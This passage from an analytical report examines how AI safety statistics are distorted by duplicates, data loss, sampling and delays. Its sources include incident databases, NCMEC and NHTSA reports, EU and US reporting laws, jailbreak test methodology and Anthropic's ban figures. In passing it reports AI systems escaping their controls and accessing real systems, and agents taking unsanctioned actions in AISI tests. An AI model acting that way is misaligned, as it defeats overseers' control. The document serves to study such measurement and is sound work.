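The result is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings, but such texts don't necessarily describe the same event. Two deepfake investment scams in different countries may have almost identical summaries, while two articles about one scam may emphasise different details. These cases depend on the language model, which receives only ten candidates. For a common type of scam, the right match might rank too low to be included.

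Timing causes a more predictable error. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, much like the webhook deduplication window discussed earlier, and the OECD warns that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A trial or official investigation can produce coverage for years, so the most serious incidents may have the most duplicate entries.

Two entries dated 14 September 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show how later news about an event can get its own entry. One describes AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic escaping their controls and accessing real systems, probably in the events that both companies had disclosed in July. The other, which the monitor labels an incident, describes how Iowa will distribute money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally attach a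 settlement to the original case.

Duplicates can also appear within the window. On 12 September, the monitor created one hazard entry for AI executives' calls to slow development and another for a commitment by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to do so. Both seem to cover the same announcement. The hazard category is also broad enough to include an executive's warning when no system has malfunctioned.

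The OECD says in one place that the monitor records around 10 incidents or hazards a day, and in another that it records an average of 30. The public total rose by about 25 a day between mid-September 2026, when it was about 17,629, and 5 December, when the OECD put it at about 19,660. This increase is a rough check on the two figures, but it may not equal the number of new entries because the OECD has also been relabelling older events with its current method.

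### Classifying the same incidents with a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify each incident by severity, cause, type of risk and legal risk level. It relies on the database's editors to decide which reports belong together, so an incident they split in two would appear twice in the tracker.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test on ten incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research classified each incident separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer. The researchers compared eight language models with these agreed answers. For severity and legal risk, they used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

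*κ* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Agreement between the two people was only 0.31 on severity, which researchers conventionally call "fair", and 0.56 on risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU scale. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two people on all five classifications.

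That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. With so few cases, one changed label can move an exact-match score by ten percentage points. The human benchmark for severity is also easy to match, because the people often disagreed with one another. MIT plans a larger test with a separate set of incidents.

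MIT also plans to reclassify the whole database with the new model and instructions. This could change the charted number of severe incidents for every past year, even though nothing new had happened. Even rerunning the same model can move incidents between categories. Opus 4.6 gave consistent ratings 94% of the time on average, while Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, did so 69% of the time. MIT describes the tracker's trends as indicative and advises users to check them with further analysis, because reports are voluntary and vary in quality.

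### Why the totals for 2025 differ

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives incident counts from both databases. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone and averaged 326 a month over six months.

If that average covers August to January, the OECD recorded about 1,956 incidents in those six months. Subtracting January leaves about 1,521 for the last five months of 2025, more than four times the AI Incident Database's full-year total. If the AI Incident Database added incidents at an even pace, it would have had about 151 in those five months, roughly a tenth of the OECD's count.

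Hazards don't explain the gap, because Stanford's chart uses a search restricted to incidents. The definitions should actually narrow it, since the AI Incident Database includes near harm and the OECD's incidents require actual harm. Three other differences remain:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An event or episode defined by an editor | A cluster of news articles |
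| Source | Submissions and editors' research, with a tilt towards English-language media | Automated, multilingual news collection |
| Merging rule | Later articles, lawsuits and settlements join the original incident | Articles after four days are likely to become new entries |

The merging rule alone probably can't account for a tenfold difference, because the OECD would have to create about ten entries for the average event, including minor ones that the press covers for a day. Its wider source and looser standards for what counts as an incident are likely to matter more. For instance, the OECD's monitor labelled an article on the growing threat from Russia's AI-equipped drones an incident, while the AI Incident Database normally requires a specific event.

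An analyst could measure how much each difference contributes by drawing a random sample of OECD entries and looking for other entries about the same events. If 120 of 200 sampled entries had no duplicate and the other 80 had one each, the weighting method from the earlier section would give a mean weight of 0.8, and the 1,521 entries would represent about 1,217 events. The analyst could then check which of the sampled events appear in the AI Incident Database and which its rules would exclude. Until somebody does this, it makes no sense to add or average the two totals.

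Stanford HAI concludes that both databases show a sharp increase in incidents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both depend heavily on the press. If journalists became more interested in AI, both counts would rise.

The OECD tries to account for this by dividing incidents by all AI news events. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a presentation on the monitor, found that this share was stable while the number of incidents rose. The monitor's website now states that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Neither result measures harm per use of AI. The share would fall, for example, if news outlets published more stories about AI companies' stock prices while the number of incidents stayed the same.

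Shares of coverage can also mislead. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share. If the number of articles about deepfakes doubles, privacy's share falls even if the number of articles about privacy stays the same.

### Past years that keep growing

Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, takes its annual chart of AI incidents from Stanford's report. It warns in the notes to both *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) that the AI Incident Database continually updates its figures for past years, so the chart may differ from the database's latest totals. It adds in the 2026 notes that undercounting is especially likely in regions with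 less media coverage.

In August, Atherton listed 148 incident IDs that editors had created between May and July 2026, after Stanford published its figure for 2025. At least 37 of them have incident dates in 2025, and at least 4 have dates in 2024. If editors removed none of the earlier entries, these additions alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 399 and the 2024 total from 233 to 237. The increase from 2024 to 2025 would then be 68% instead of 55%.

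The first published figure for a year therefore tends to understate growth. As with late verdicts, an analyst should compare counts taken equally long after each year ended, using saved snapshots to compare the 2025 count as of early 2026 with the 2024 count as of early 2025.

Dividing by past completeness would be unreliable here, because editors don't add old incidents at a steady rate. Atherton describes seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, then searching older local coverage. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. The search made the database more complete, but a map of incidents would appear to show a sudden outbreak there. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country.

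The rate at which incidents are added also depends on how much work editors do. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most submitters had contributed only one. The most active were current or former editors. According to Atherton, the number of incident IDs added to the database rose from 108 between November 2025 and January 2026 to 148 between May and July. That 37% rise could reflect more harm, more coverage or more hours of editing.

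Counts for individual companies are even less stable. If editors discover that two names refer to the same company, they merge the entries, which can suddenly raise the company's incident count. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record when they downloaded the data. They also warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a measure of exposure, such as how many people used each system.

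### A surge in reports from one company

Press coverage is only one source for public incident counts. The *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of reports: those by citizens and journalists, voluntary reports by organisations, and mandatory reports by organisations. It recommends combining all three because each misses cases on its own. Company reports make the counts somewhat less dependent on the press, but the counts then also depend on what each company looks for.

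When online services become aware of child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received about 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and about 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the total for 2025 had passed one million, and that the vast majority came from Amazon.

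Amazon found matches with known abuse material when it scanned data it had collected from outside sources to train AI models. It told Bloomberg that it removed the material before training. Its reports therefore concerned existing images in datasets and were not evidence that people had used Amazon's models to create new ones. Amazon also said it had deliberately set a broad threshold for matches, which produces false positives. According to NCMEC, the reports lacked the information about the material's origin that investigators would need to act on them.

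The label "AI-related" covered users who asked a model to produce abuse material, people who shared AI-generated images, and companies that found old images in their training data. Only the first two are misuse of an AI system. Someone who took the total as a measure of misuse would conclude that misuse grew about fifteenfold in a year.

The growth in reports from other sources depends heavily on Amazon's exact share. If Amazon filed 90% of one million reports, other sources filed 100,000, about 50% more than the whole 2024 total. If it filed 80%, they filed 200,000, three times the 2024 total. A count by company and type of event would show the actual growth. The combined total mainly reflects one large company starting to report the results of a very large scan.

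Removing duplicates would not have fixed this. Each report could have concerned a different file and still have misled readers about what was increasing.

### Several companies reporting one crash

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles or advanced driver assistance. The rule covers companies that make the vehicles, develop the driving software or operate the vehicles, so two or more companies may report the same crash. Each may also send a corrected version later.

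If a manufacturer files a report and then an update, and the operator files its own report, the public data can contain three rows for one crash. NHTSA supplies the fields needed to merge them. A report identifier and version number link each report to its updates, and a field called "Same Incident ID" links reports of the same crash from different companies. An analyst should keep the latest version of each report, then count each incident once. Deleting rows that share a date and city could discard separate crashes in a place with many robotaxis.

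These rules work better than matching news articles because NHTSA can compare vehicle details and ask the companies questions. They still miss crashes that no company knew about. A car that automatically sends crash data to its manufacturer will produce more reports than one that doesn't, even if both crash equally often. NHTSA cautions that the totals don't account for the number of vehicles or how far they travel.

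Changes in reporting rules also affect the trend. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and set a property damage threshold of $1,000 for minor ones involving automated vehicles. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date could partly result from the new threshold.

### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

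New laws require some AI developers to report incidents directly to governments. These reports could eventually provide counts that depend less on journalists, but the laws differ in their deadlines, definitions and recipients.

| Law | Who reports | Main deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model providers, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
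| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers, to national authorities | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

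An amendment that took effect in July 2026 set the dates for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Under the high-risk rules, the reporting deadline shortens to ten days if someone has died and to two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. An organisation that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must inform both the provider and the authorities. One event can therefore produce an initial report, a completed report and a notice from that organisation, potentially in several countries, and an authority that counts documents would count the event at least three times.

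The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out a similar sequence of reports. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, then updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident that took six months to resolve could generate about eight reports. A count of reports would then depend more on how long incidents took to resolve than on how many occurred.

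California's Office of Emergency Services may receive several accounts of the same incident, because both developers and members of the public can report to it. Developers can amend an earlier report as they learn more, and they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Anonymity protects the people and companies involved, but it will make it difficult for outsiders to check whether the office has merged the accounts correctly.

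Different reporting deadlines can cause one incident to be counted in two months. A developer that identifies an incident on 20 January 2027 must report it to New York by 23 January but has until 4 February to report it to California. If it files the California report in February, anyone adding the two states' monthly totals would count the incident once in each month. Using the date of the incident would put both reports in the same month, but the analyst would still need to recognise them as one event, and the laws don't create a shared identifier that would make this easy.

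All these laws also set a higher threshold than the public databases do. California's law covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a frontier model that leads to death or injury. Nearly all the scams, deepfakes and faulty court filings in the AI Incident Database would not qualify. So if a state reported two critical incidents in 2027 and a public database listed hundreds of incidents, both counts could be correct.

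## Comparing how well safety metrics withstand pipeline faults

Even if companies and governments agree on what to count, their records will contain copies, gaps and late entries. These faults barely change some safety metrics but make others meaningless. The table below rates nine common metrics against five faults. "Strong" means the fault barely changes the metric, "partial" means the effect depends on circumstances, and "weak" means the fault can change the metric a lot. The ratings assume nobody has removed copies, applied sampling weights or otherwise corrected the figures.

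| Metric | Copies | Random loss | Content-dependent loss | Sampling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw refusal count | Weak: each copy adds one | Weak: falls by the share lost | Weak: falls by an unknown share | Weak: falls to the share kept | Partial: too low until late records arrive |
| Refusals per request | Partial: safe only if all requests gain copies equally | Strong: refusals and requests shrink together | Weak: refusals shrink more than requests | Partial: needs one sampling rate for all requests | Partial: needs refusals and requests to arrive equally fast |
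| Share of conversations with at least one refusal | Strong: each conversation counts once | Partial: depends on refusals per conversation | Weak: refused conversations look normal or disappear | Weak, unless the sampler keeps whole conversations | Partial: a refusal may arrive after the count |
| Accounts banned | Strong: each account counts once | Partial: heavy offenders still leave evidence | Weak: reviewers never see some offenders | Weak: light offenders usually escape | Weak: bans wait for reviews |
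| Prevalence from a labelled random sample | Partial: copied requests are likelier to enter the sample | Strong: surviving requests are still representative | Weak: missing requests can't enter the sample | Strong: the method relies on random sampling | Partial: correct once reviewers finish |
| Jailbreak success on a fixed test set | Strong: each attempt has a known identifier | Strong: testers can find and rerun missing attempts | Partial: crashes may remove the hardest prompts | Strong: testers run every prompt | Strong: testers wait for every result |
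| Public incident count | Partial: editors merge most repeated reports | Partial: other reports may cover the same incident | Weak: incidents without coverage never appear | Weak: nobody knows each incident's chance of selection | Weak: editors add old incidents for years |
| Time to detection | Strong: only the first alert matters | Partial: the next alert may come soon after | Weak: undetected incidents have no detection time | Weak: long gaps between checks | Weak: slow discoveries are missing at first |
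| "Nothing was found" | Strong: copying an empty result adds nothing | Weak: one lost record can hide an event | Weak: the missing records may be the ones that matter | Weak: the sample usually misses rare events | Weak: a reviewer may find something later |

Content-dependent loss is the most damaging fault, because every metric except jailbreak success on a fixed test set is weak against it. That metric holds up better because testers choose the prompts, so they know how many results to expect.

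Each metric's rating for copies depends on how the metric is calculated. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (Jesus, Baquero and Almeida, 2011) explains that duplicate values can change a count, sum, average or median, but not a minimum, a maximum or the number of distinct values. Copies therefore don't change the number of refused conversations, which is a count of distinct values, or the time of the first alert, which is a minimum. However, if a copy gets a new conversation identifier, as can happen when an agent's session forks, it is counted as a separate conversation.

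One drawback of counting distinct values is that daily totals don't add up to a weekly total. A conversation with one refusal at 23:55 and another at 00:05 is counted in both days' totals but only once in the week's. The team has to calculate the weekly figure from the conversation identifiers.

### Rates and conversation shares

As the *a*/*b* formula shows, a fault leaves a refusal rate unchanged only if it affects refusals and other requests equally. Sending both kinds of record through the same pipeline doesn't guarantee this. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a lab experiment at Microsoft in which shrinking a record from 24 KB to 3 KB reduced losses from 30% to 4%. Suppose the invented service's refusal records are large because they contain the whole conversation, and its other records are small. If the same loss rates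 applied, its true refusal rate of 0.200% would appear as about 0.146%.

Counting distinct conversations gives some protection against loss as well as copies. If each refusal record independently has a 30% chance of disappearing, the service misses a conversation with *k* refusals only if it loses all *k* records:

chance of missing the conversation = 0.3^*k*

The chance is 30% for a conversation with one refusal, 9% for two and 2.7% for three.

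The benefit therefore depends on how the refusals are spread across conversations. The invented service's 2,000 refusals occurred in 800 conversations. If half of those conversations had two refusals and half had three, the service would identify about 753 of the 800 conversations, or 94%. If 650 had one refusal and 150 had nine, as in an earlier example, it would identify only about 605, or 76%.

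Repeated refusals in a conversation don't keep it in the count if the whole conversation is lost, for example because one customer's logging fails. If a random 30% of conversations are lost, the number of conversations with a refusal falls from 800 to 560, but the total also falls from 200,000 to 140,000, so the share stays at 0.4%.

Losing individual records at random affects the share differently. With about five requests per conversation, nearly every conversation still has at least one record in the store, so the denominator barely changes. In the 650-and-150 example, the share falls from 0.40% to about 0.30%, while refusals per request stay at 0.20%. If the conversation share falls while the request rate holds steady, a team should check for scattered losses before concluding that users' behaviour has changed.

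### Prevalence from labelled samples

Prevalence is the share of requests, messages or views that involve a violation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has estimated prevalence daily at Pinterest for over a year. The system oversamples items that many people saw or that a model scored as risky, has a language model label the sample, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

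This makes prevalence more robust than a count of removals to changes in a company's enforcement. If Pinterest lowered the score at which it removes content, removals would rise immediately, but the prevalence estimate doesn't directly depend on that threshold. If the risk scores become less accurate, the main effect is usually a wider margin of error. Losing records of violating content would still make the estimate too low, because the weights can't account for views that were never logged.

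Labelling errors are another weakness, because when violations are rare, false positives can outnumber real ones. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect. It relabels the same items and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to policy experts.

Facebook (2021) gave another reason to prefer prevalence over figures based on what a company removes. It had previously emphasised its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its software found before users reported it. For hate speech, this rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but it did not measure the content that Facebook missed. A logging fault could also raise the rate. Suppose software finds 970 of 1,000 removed posts and users report the other 30. If a fault loses 20 of the user reports and those posts stay up, the proactive rate rises from 97% to 99%.

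### Jailbreak tests with a fixed set of prompts

Fixed tests can still lose results. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a jailbreak test also lost the results for 23 of its 500 prompts, and 48 of the other 477 succeeded. The observed success rate would be 10.1%, but the rate for the full set could be from 9.6% to 14.2%, depending on the missing results. The testers would at least know that 23 results were missing, whereas most people reading a production log don't know how many records it lost.

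Even when no results are missing, scores can vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A two-point drop in jailbreak rate between model versions could also be noise if testers ran each prompt only once.

The number of attempts per prompt matters even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The first method counted as successful on a prompt if the best of 392 responses was harmful, but the second got only one response per prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

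The program that judges success can also bias the comparison. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

Even a perfect jailbreak test doesn't measure how often people attack the service. The test's success rate could be 10% whether the service receives ten attacks a day or ten million, and real attackers may use prompts that work much more or less often than the test prompts.

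Testing with ordinary conversations comes closer to real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write new final responses. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour in these responses with OpenAI's estimates from production. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most relevant to AI agents. Such a test can help identify which failures are common in ordinary chats, but it cannot replace counting current attacks.

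### Bans, public incidents and detection times

How well a ban count withstands pipeline faults depends on the rule for banning accounts. In an earlier example, one automated account sent 300 of the invented service's 500 violations and 100 other accounts sent two each. Suppose reviewers work from a store that has lost 30% of its records at random. The service bans about 92 of the 101 accounts if one confirmed violation is enough for a ban, but only about 50 if the rule requires two. The two-violation rule is also vulnerable to duplicate records, which could make one violation look like two.

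Public incident counts have a similar pattern. If news reports disappeared at random, an incident with one report would be far more likely to drop out of the database than one with five. The database would then contain a larger share of widely reported incidents, even though the reports were lost regardless of how serious each incident was.

Time to detection is the gap between the start of an incident and its discovery. Suppose a monitor sends an alert every hour while an incident continues. If each alert has a 30% chance of getting lost, detection takes 26 minutes longer on average. If the pipeline keeps only 1% of alerts, detection takes 99 hours longer on average.

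A company that has just begun measuring detection times can look much faster than it is. Suppose it has ten incidents in January and discovers six after one week and the other four after 26 weeks. In February, its average detection time appears to be one week. By August, the average has risen to 11 weeks, although the company has become no slower. A company that searches its old records more thoroughly can also report a worse average, because it finds incidents it would otherwise have missed. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered an incident from January.

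### One confirmed incident compared with a zero

One well-documented incident is enough to show that something can happen. Duplicate records may make it look like two incidents, and lost or delayed records may hide others, but "at least one" remains true. For example, AISI's tests can be counted as producing 1, 10 or 19 incidents, and each count supports the claim that an agent took unsanctioned action. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly describe some red teaming as a type of "existence proof", which can be valuable without measuring how often a failure occurs. The main danger is wrongly confirming an incident, so someone should check the original evidence.

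A single missed event can make a zero wrong. Suppose one serious event occurs at the invented service and leaves one record. If the pipeline loses 30% of records at random, there is a 30% chance of a false zero. Now suppose the pipeline also samples 1% of the surviving records and reviewers have judged 60% of the sample. The chance that they know about the event is

0.7 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0042

or about 0.4%. A report of "no serious events" would then be almost certain whether or not the event had happened.

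Even if the pipeline loses no records, finding no failures in a sample of 100,000 requests is still compatible, by the rule of three, with a failure rate of about 0.003%, or 30 failures a day at the invented service.

### Sample ratio checks in online experiments

Companies that test product changes have developed a simple check for missing data. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares the results. If it assigned half the users to each but the data contains noticeably more users from one version, some records are probably missing or wrong. Engineers call this imbalance a sample ratio mismatch.

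Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's A/B tests had a sample ratio mismatch. In one test, MSN increased the number of images in a rotating display from 12 to 16, and engagement seemed to fall because some users engaged so much with the new version that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After the team fixed the problem, the result reversed. A safety team that removes bots before calculating a refusal rate could make a similar mistake, because many attackers use automated accounts.

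The check uses a chi-square statistic, which compares the observed number in each group with the expected number:

*χ*² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

Microsoft investigates a test if a mismatch in group sizes as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 0.05% of the time. Suppose the invented service tries a new classifier on a random half of its 200,000 conversations, and the store holds 100,000 conversations from the old version but only 98,000 from the new one. With 99,000 expected in each group, *χ*² is 20.2. A difference this large would occur by chance about 0.0007% of the time, so the test fails the check.

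However, a sample ratio check can miss faults that affect only refusals. Suppose the classifiers behave identically and each half has 400 conversations with a refusal, but the logging software for the new version loses 30% of those conversations. The store then holds 100,000 conversations from one half and 99,880 from the other. The resulting *χ*² is only 0.07, so the data easily passes. The team would wrongly conclude that the new classifier had cut the share of conversations with a refusal by 30%.

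One solution is to run the same classifier on both halves and change only the logging software. The two halves should then have about the same number of refused conversations. If the store holds 400 from one and 280 from the other, *χ*² is 21.2 and the team has found the fault. The team can't use this check on refusals in an ordinary test of two classifiers, because a difference in refusals may be the effect it is trying to measure.

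Teams should also avoid checking results repeatedly with a test designed for a single look, since each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) covers tests that remain valid when analysts check as the data arrives. It also warns that faulty data cleaning can remove particular kinds of observation, the type of loss most likely to distort a comparison.

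Equal data loss in both groups of an experiment can still make the results misleading. Gupchup and colleagues describe a Skype experiment that tested a version intended to improve video. Both groups lost over 10% of their video records, and the results showed no significant change. Most of the lost data probably came from people with poor connections, who might have responded differently to the new version. The team recalculated the results under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about the missing records. The change in how long video was frozen ranged from a 2.47% decrease to a 2.43% increase, so the experiment was inconclusive.

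Skype generally tolerated data loss of up to 5%, a threshold based on simulations of how often missing data would reverse a decision. Gupchup and colleagues stress that no single threshold suits every experiment. A safety team would also have to apply its threshold to refusal records rather than all traffic.

### Injecting faults into a day of records

A team can measure the robustness of its own metrics by deliberately damaging a copy of its data. This is called fault injection, and it has five steps:

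1. Choose a day for which all records and verdicts have arrived, and save the correct value of each metric.
2. Make a copy of the raw records and add one known fault, such as losing 30% of refusals. Keep a list of every record changed.
3. Run the usual counting job on the damaged copy.
4. Record how much each metric changed and whether the job gave a warning.
5. Repeat with other faults, severities and random selections, then combine faults.

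Engineers who work with data streams already use similar methods. In *An Exploratory Study of How Specialists Deal with Testing in Data Stream* (2019), 19 participants reported testing with replayed or artificial streams, and 83% of respondents considered it helpful for the tools to simulate faults. *Generating Reproducible Out-of-Order Data Streams*, by Grulich, Traub and colleagues, presents an open-source program that adds chosen delays to real data and puts the records in the same wrong order each time, so a team can fix its counting job and rerun the same test.

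The team should add faults before labelling, so that the labeller works from the damaged evidence. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) did this to test how well investigators could reconstruct attacks from incomplete records. It dropped raw events at several rates and repeated each test with five random selections.

The results below are for the invented service, assuming that 650 conversations had one refusal and 150 had nine, each violation occurred in a separate conversation, and the model answered all 500 violating requests. One confirmed violation leads to a ban, and reviewers work from the damaged records. The counting job doesn't remove copies or apply weights. The percentages are average changes over many repetitions, calculated from the probabilities.

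| Fault added | Refusal count | Refusals per request | Share of conversations refused | Violation prevalence | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct value) | 2,000 | 0.200% | 0.400% | 0.050% | 101 |
| Copies: 15% extra refusal records, 2% extra others | +15% | +13% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random loss of 30% of records | −30% | 0 | −24% | 0 | −9% |
| Random loss of 30% of conversations | −30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9% |
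| Loss of 30% of refusals and violations, 1% of others | −30% | −29% | −24% | −29% | −9% |
| Random sampling of 1% of requests | −99% | 0 | −50% | 0 | −97% |
| Last two hours of records late | −8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1% |
| 40% of verdicts late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to −40% | −16% |

The refusal count changes in six of the seven tests. The number of refusals per request changes in only two, but the faults in those two tests are realistic, and readers could not detect either one from the published rate. When verdicts arrive late, the change in prevalence depends on whether the job excludes requests without a verdict or counts them as safe.

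Sampling halves the conversation share in this example because, when the service keeps 1% of requests, most conversations still in the store have only one request left. The share of conversations with a refusal therefore approaches the share of requests that are refusals, which is half as large. Multiplying the number of refused conversations by 100 wouldn't fix this, because a conversation with nine refusals is about nine times as likely to have a refusal left in the store as a conversation with one.

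The team should report the spread of results as well as the average, because a metric with an average change of zero can still be imprecise, especially under 1% sampling.

A comparison should also check which records changed, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In an example from cybersecurity, *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 attacks and created versions of the logs under seven conditions, including sampling, shorter retention and deliberate removal of evidence. AI agents investigated ten of the attacks, and the researchers checked whether the records cited in each report were enough to prove what the attacker had done.

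When the agents had only the logs from individual computers, without network logs, the share of provable actions that their reports supported fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions that the original reports had supported no longer had enough evidence, and the agents had found support for other actions instead.

Wang and colleagues also compared losses of the same size. Complete logs contained enough evidence for 97.3% of the attackers' actions. Removing crucial records reduced this to 85.3%, but removing the same number of harmless background records left it unchanged. The experiment concerned investigations rather than safety counts, but it is good evidence that the percentage of records lost is a poor measure of the damage.

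Partial data loss can do more harm than complete loss. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) removed traces from 0% to 100% of services, in steps of ten percentage points, to test a tool that finds the causes of software faults. On one of two systems, accuracy fell as more traces disappeared but recovered once they were all gone, apparently because incomplete traces had misled the tool. A safety team should therefore test small and medium losses as well as a complete outage.

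The best result for a damaged dataset is often a warning rather than a number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording missing events as failures so that gaps remain visible. If the service loses 30% of its refusals, a job that returns "incomplete" handles the fault better than one that returns a count of 1,400. Fault injection can't reveal events that were missing from the original records, so the team still needs test events and comparisons with the gateway's logs.

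### The case for keeping raw counts

The raw refusal count performs badly in the fault-injection test because it is sensitive to faults, but this also makes it useful for detecting them. If the invented service loses 30% of all records at random, its refusal rate stays at 0.200%, while the count drops from 2,000 to 1,400. Chance alone would typically move the count by only about 6%, even with refusals clustered as in the test. A team that published only the rate could lose records for months without noticing.

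Rates can also be misleading when the denominator changes. If a new customer adds a million harmless automated requests a day, the refusal rate halves to 0.1%, although existing users encounter just as many refusals. If normal traffic doubles and prevalence stays at 0.05%, violations rise from 500 to 1,000. Reviewers then have twice as much work, and more people may be harmed.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026. That number helps NCMEC plan for how many reports it will need to handle, whatever share of ChatGPT conversations they represent. As with Amazon's reports, it is much weaker evidence of how common abuse is.

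User reports and prevalence estimates can each provide information that the other lacks. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports at Pinterest. Some users seek out harmful content and don't report it, while a few posts can prompt many complaints.

Analysts should investigate a sudden change in a raw count before drawing conclusions about the model. In the earlier hypothetical example, the attacker's requests raised the service's refusals from 2,000 to 8,500, but a stricter classifier or a logging fault could have produced the same number.

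## Checking and publishing a safety count

People who read a published safety figure usually can't see the records behind it. They can see the wording around the figure, earlier versions of the same page and a few outside sources. These are often enough to rule out some explanations for a change and to show what to ask the publisher. An audit can follow these steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the page and write down the exact unit and period.
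2. Check that the parts add up to the total.
3. Collect the same figure for earlier periods, and look for changes in the unit, the rules or the detection methods.
4. Divide related figures by one another, after asking whether they concern the same group of events.
5. List what could have caused a change, and what each cause would do to the other figures.
6. Look for an outside count of the same events.
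7. Send the publisher any remaining questions, and treat them as open until it answers.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub is a good test case because the company has published the same kinds of enforcement figures for four half-years in a row.

### The rise in banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 in the version of the page dated 23 July 2026. The earlier figures come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 versions. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

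| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. At least five things could have contributed, and each would show up differently in Anthropic's data.

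| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More users | Active and new accounts each month |
| Bulk sign-ups, in which one operator opens thousands of accounts | The age of accounts when Anthropic banned them, and how many shared a payment method or network address |
| New detection | Weekly bans by classifier version, and a rerun of the old classifiers on 2026 traffic |
| Changed rules | Bans by the rule that the user broke |
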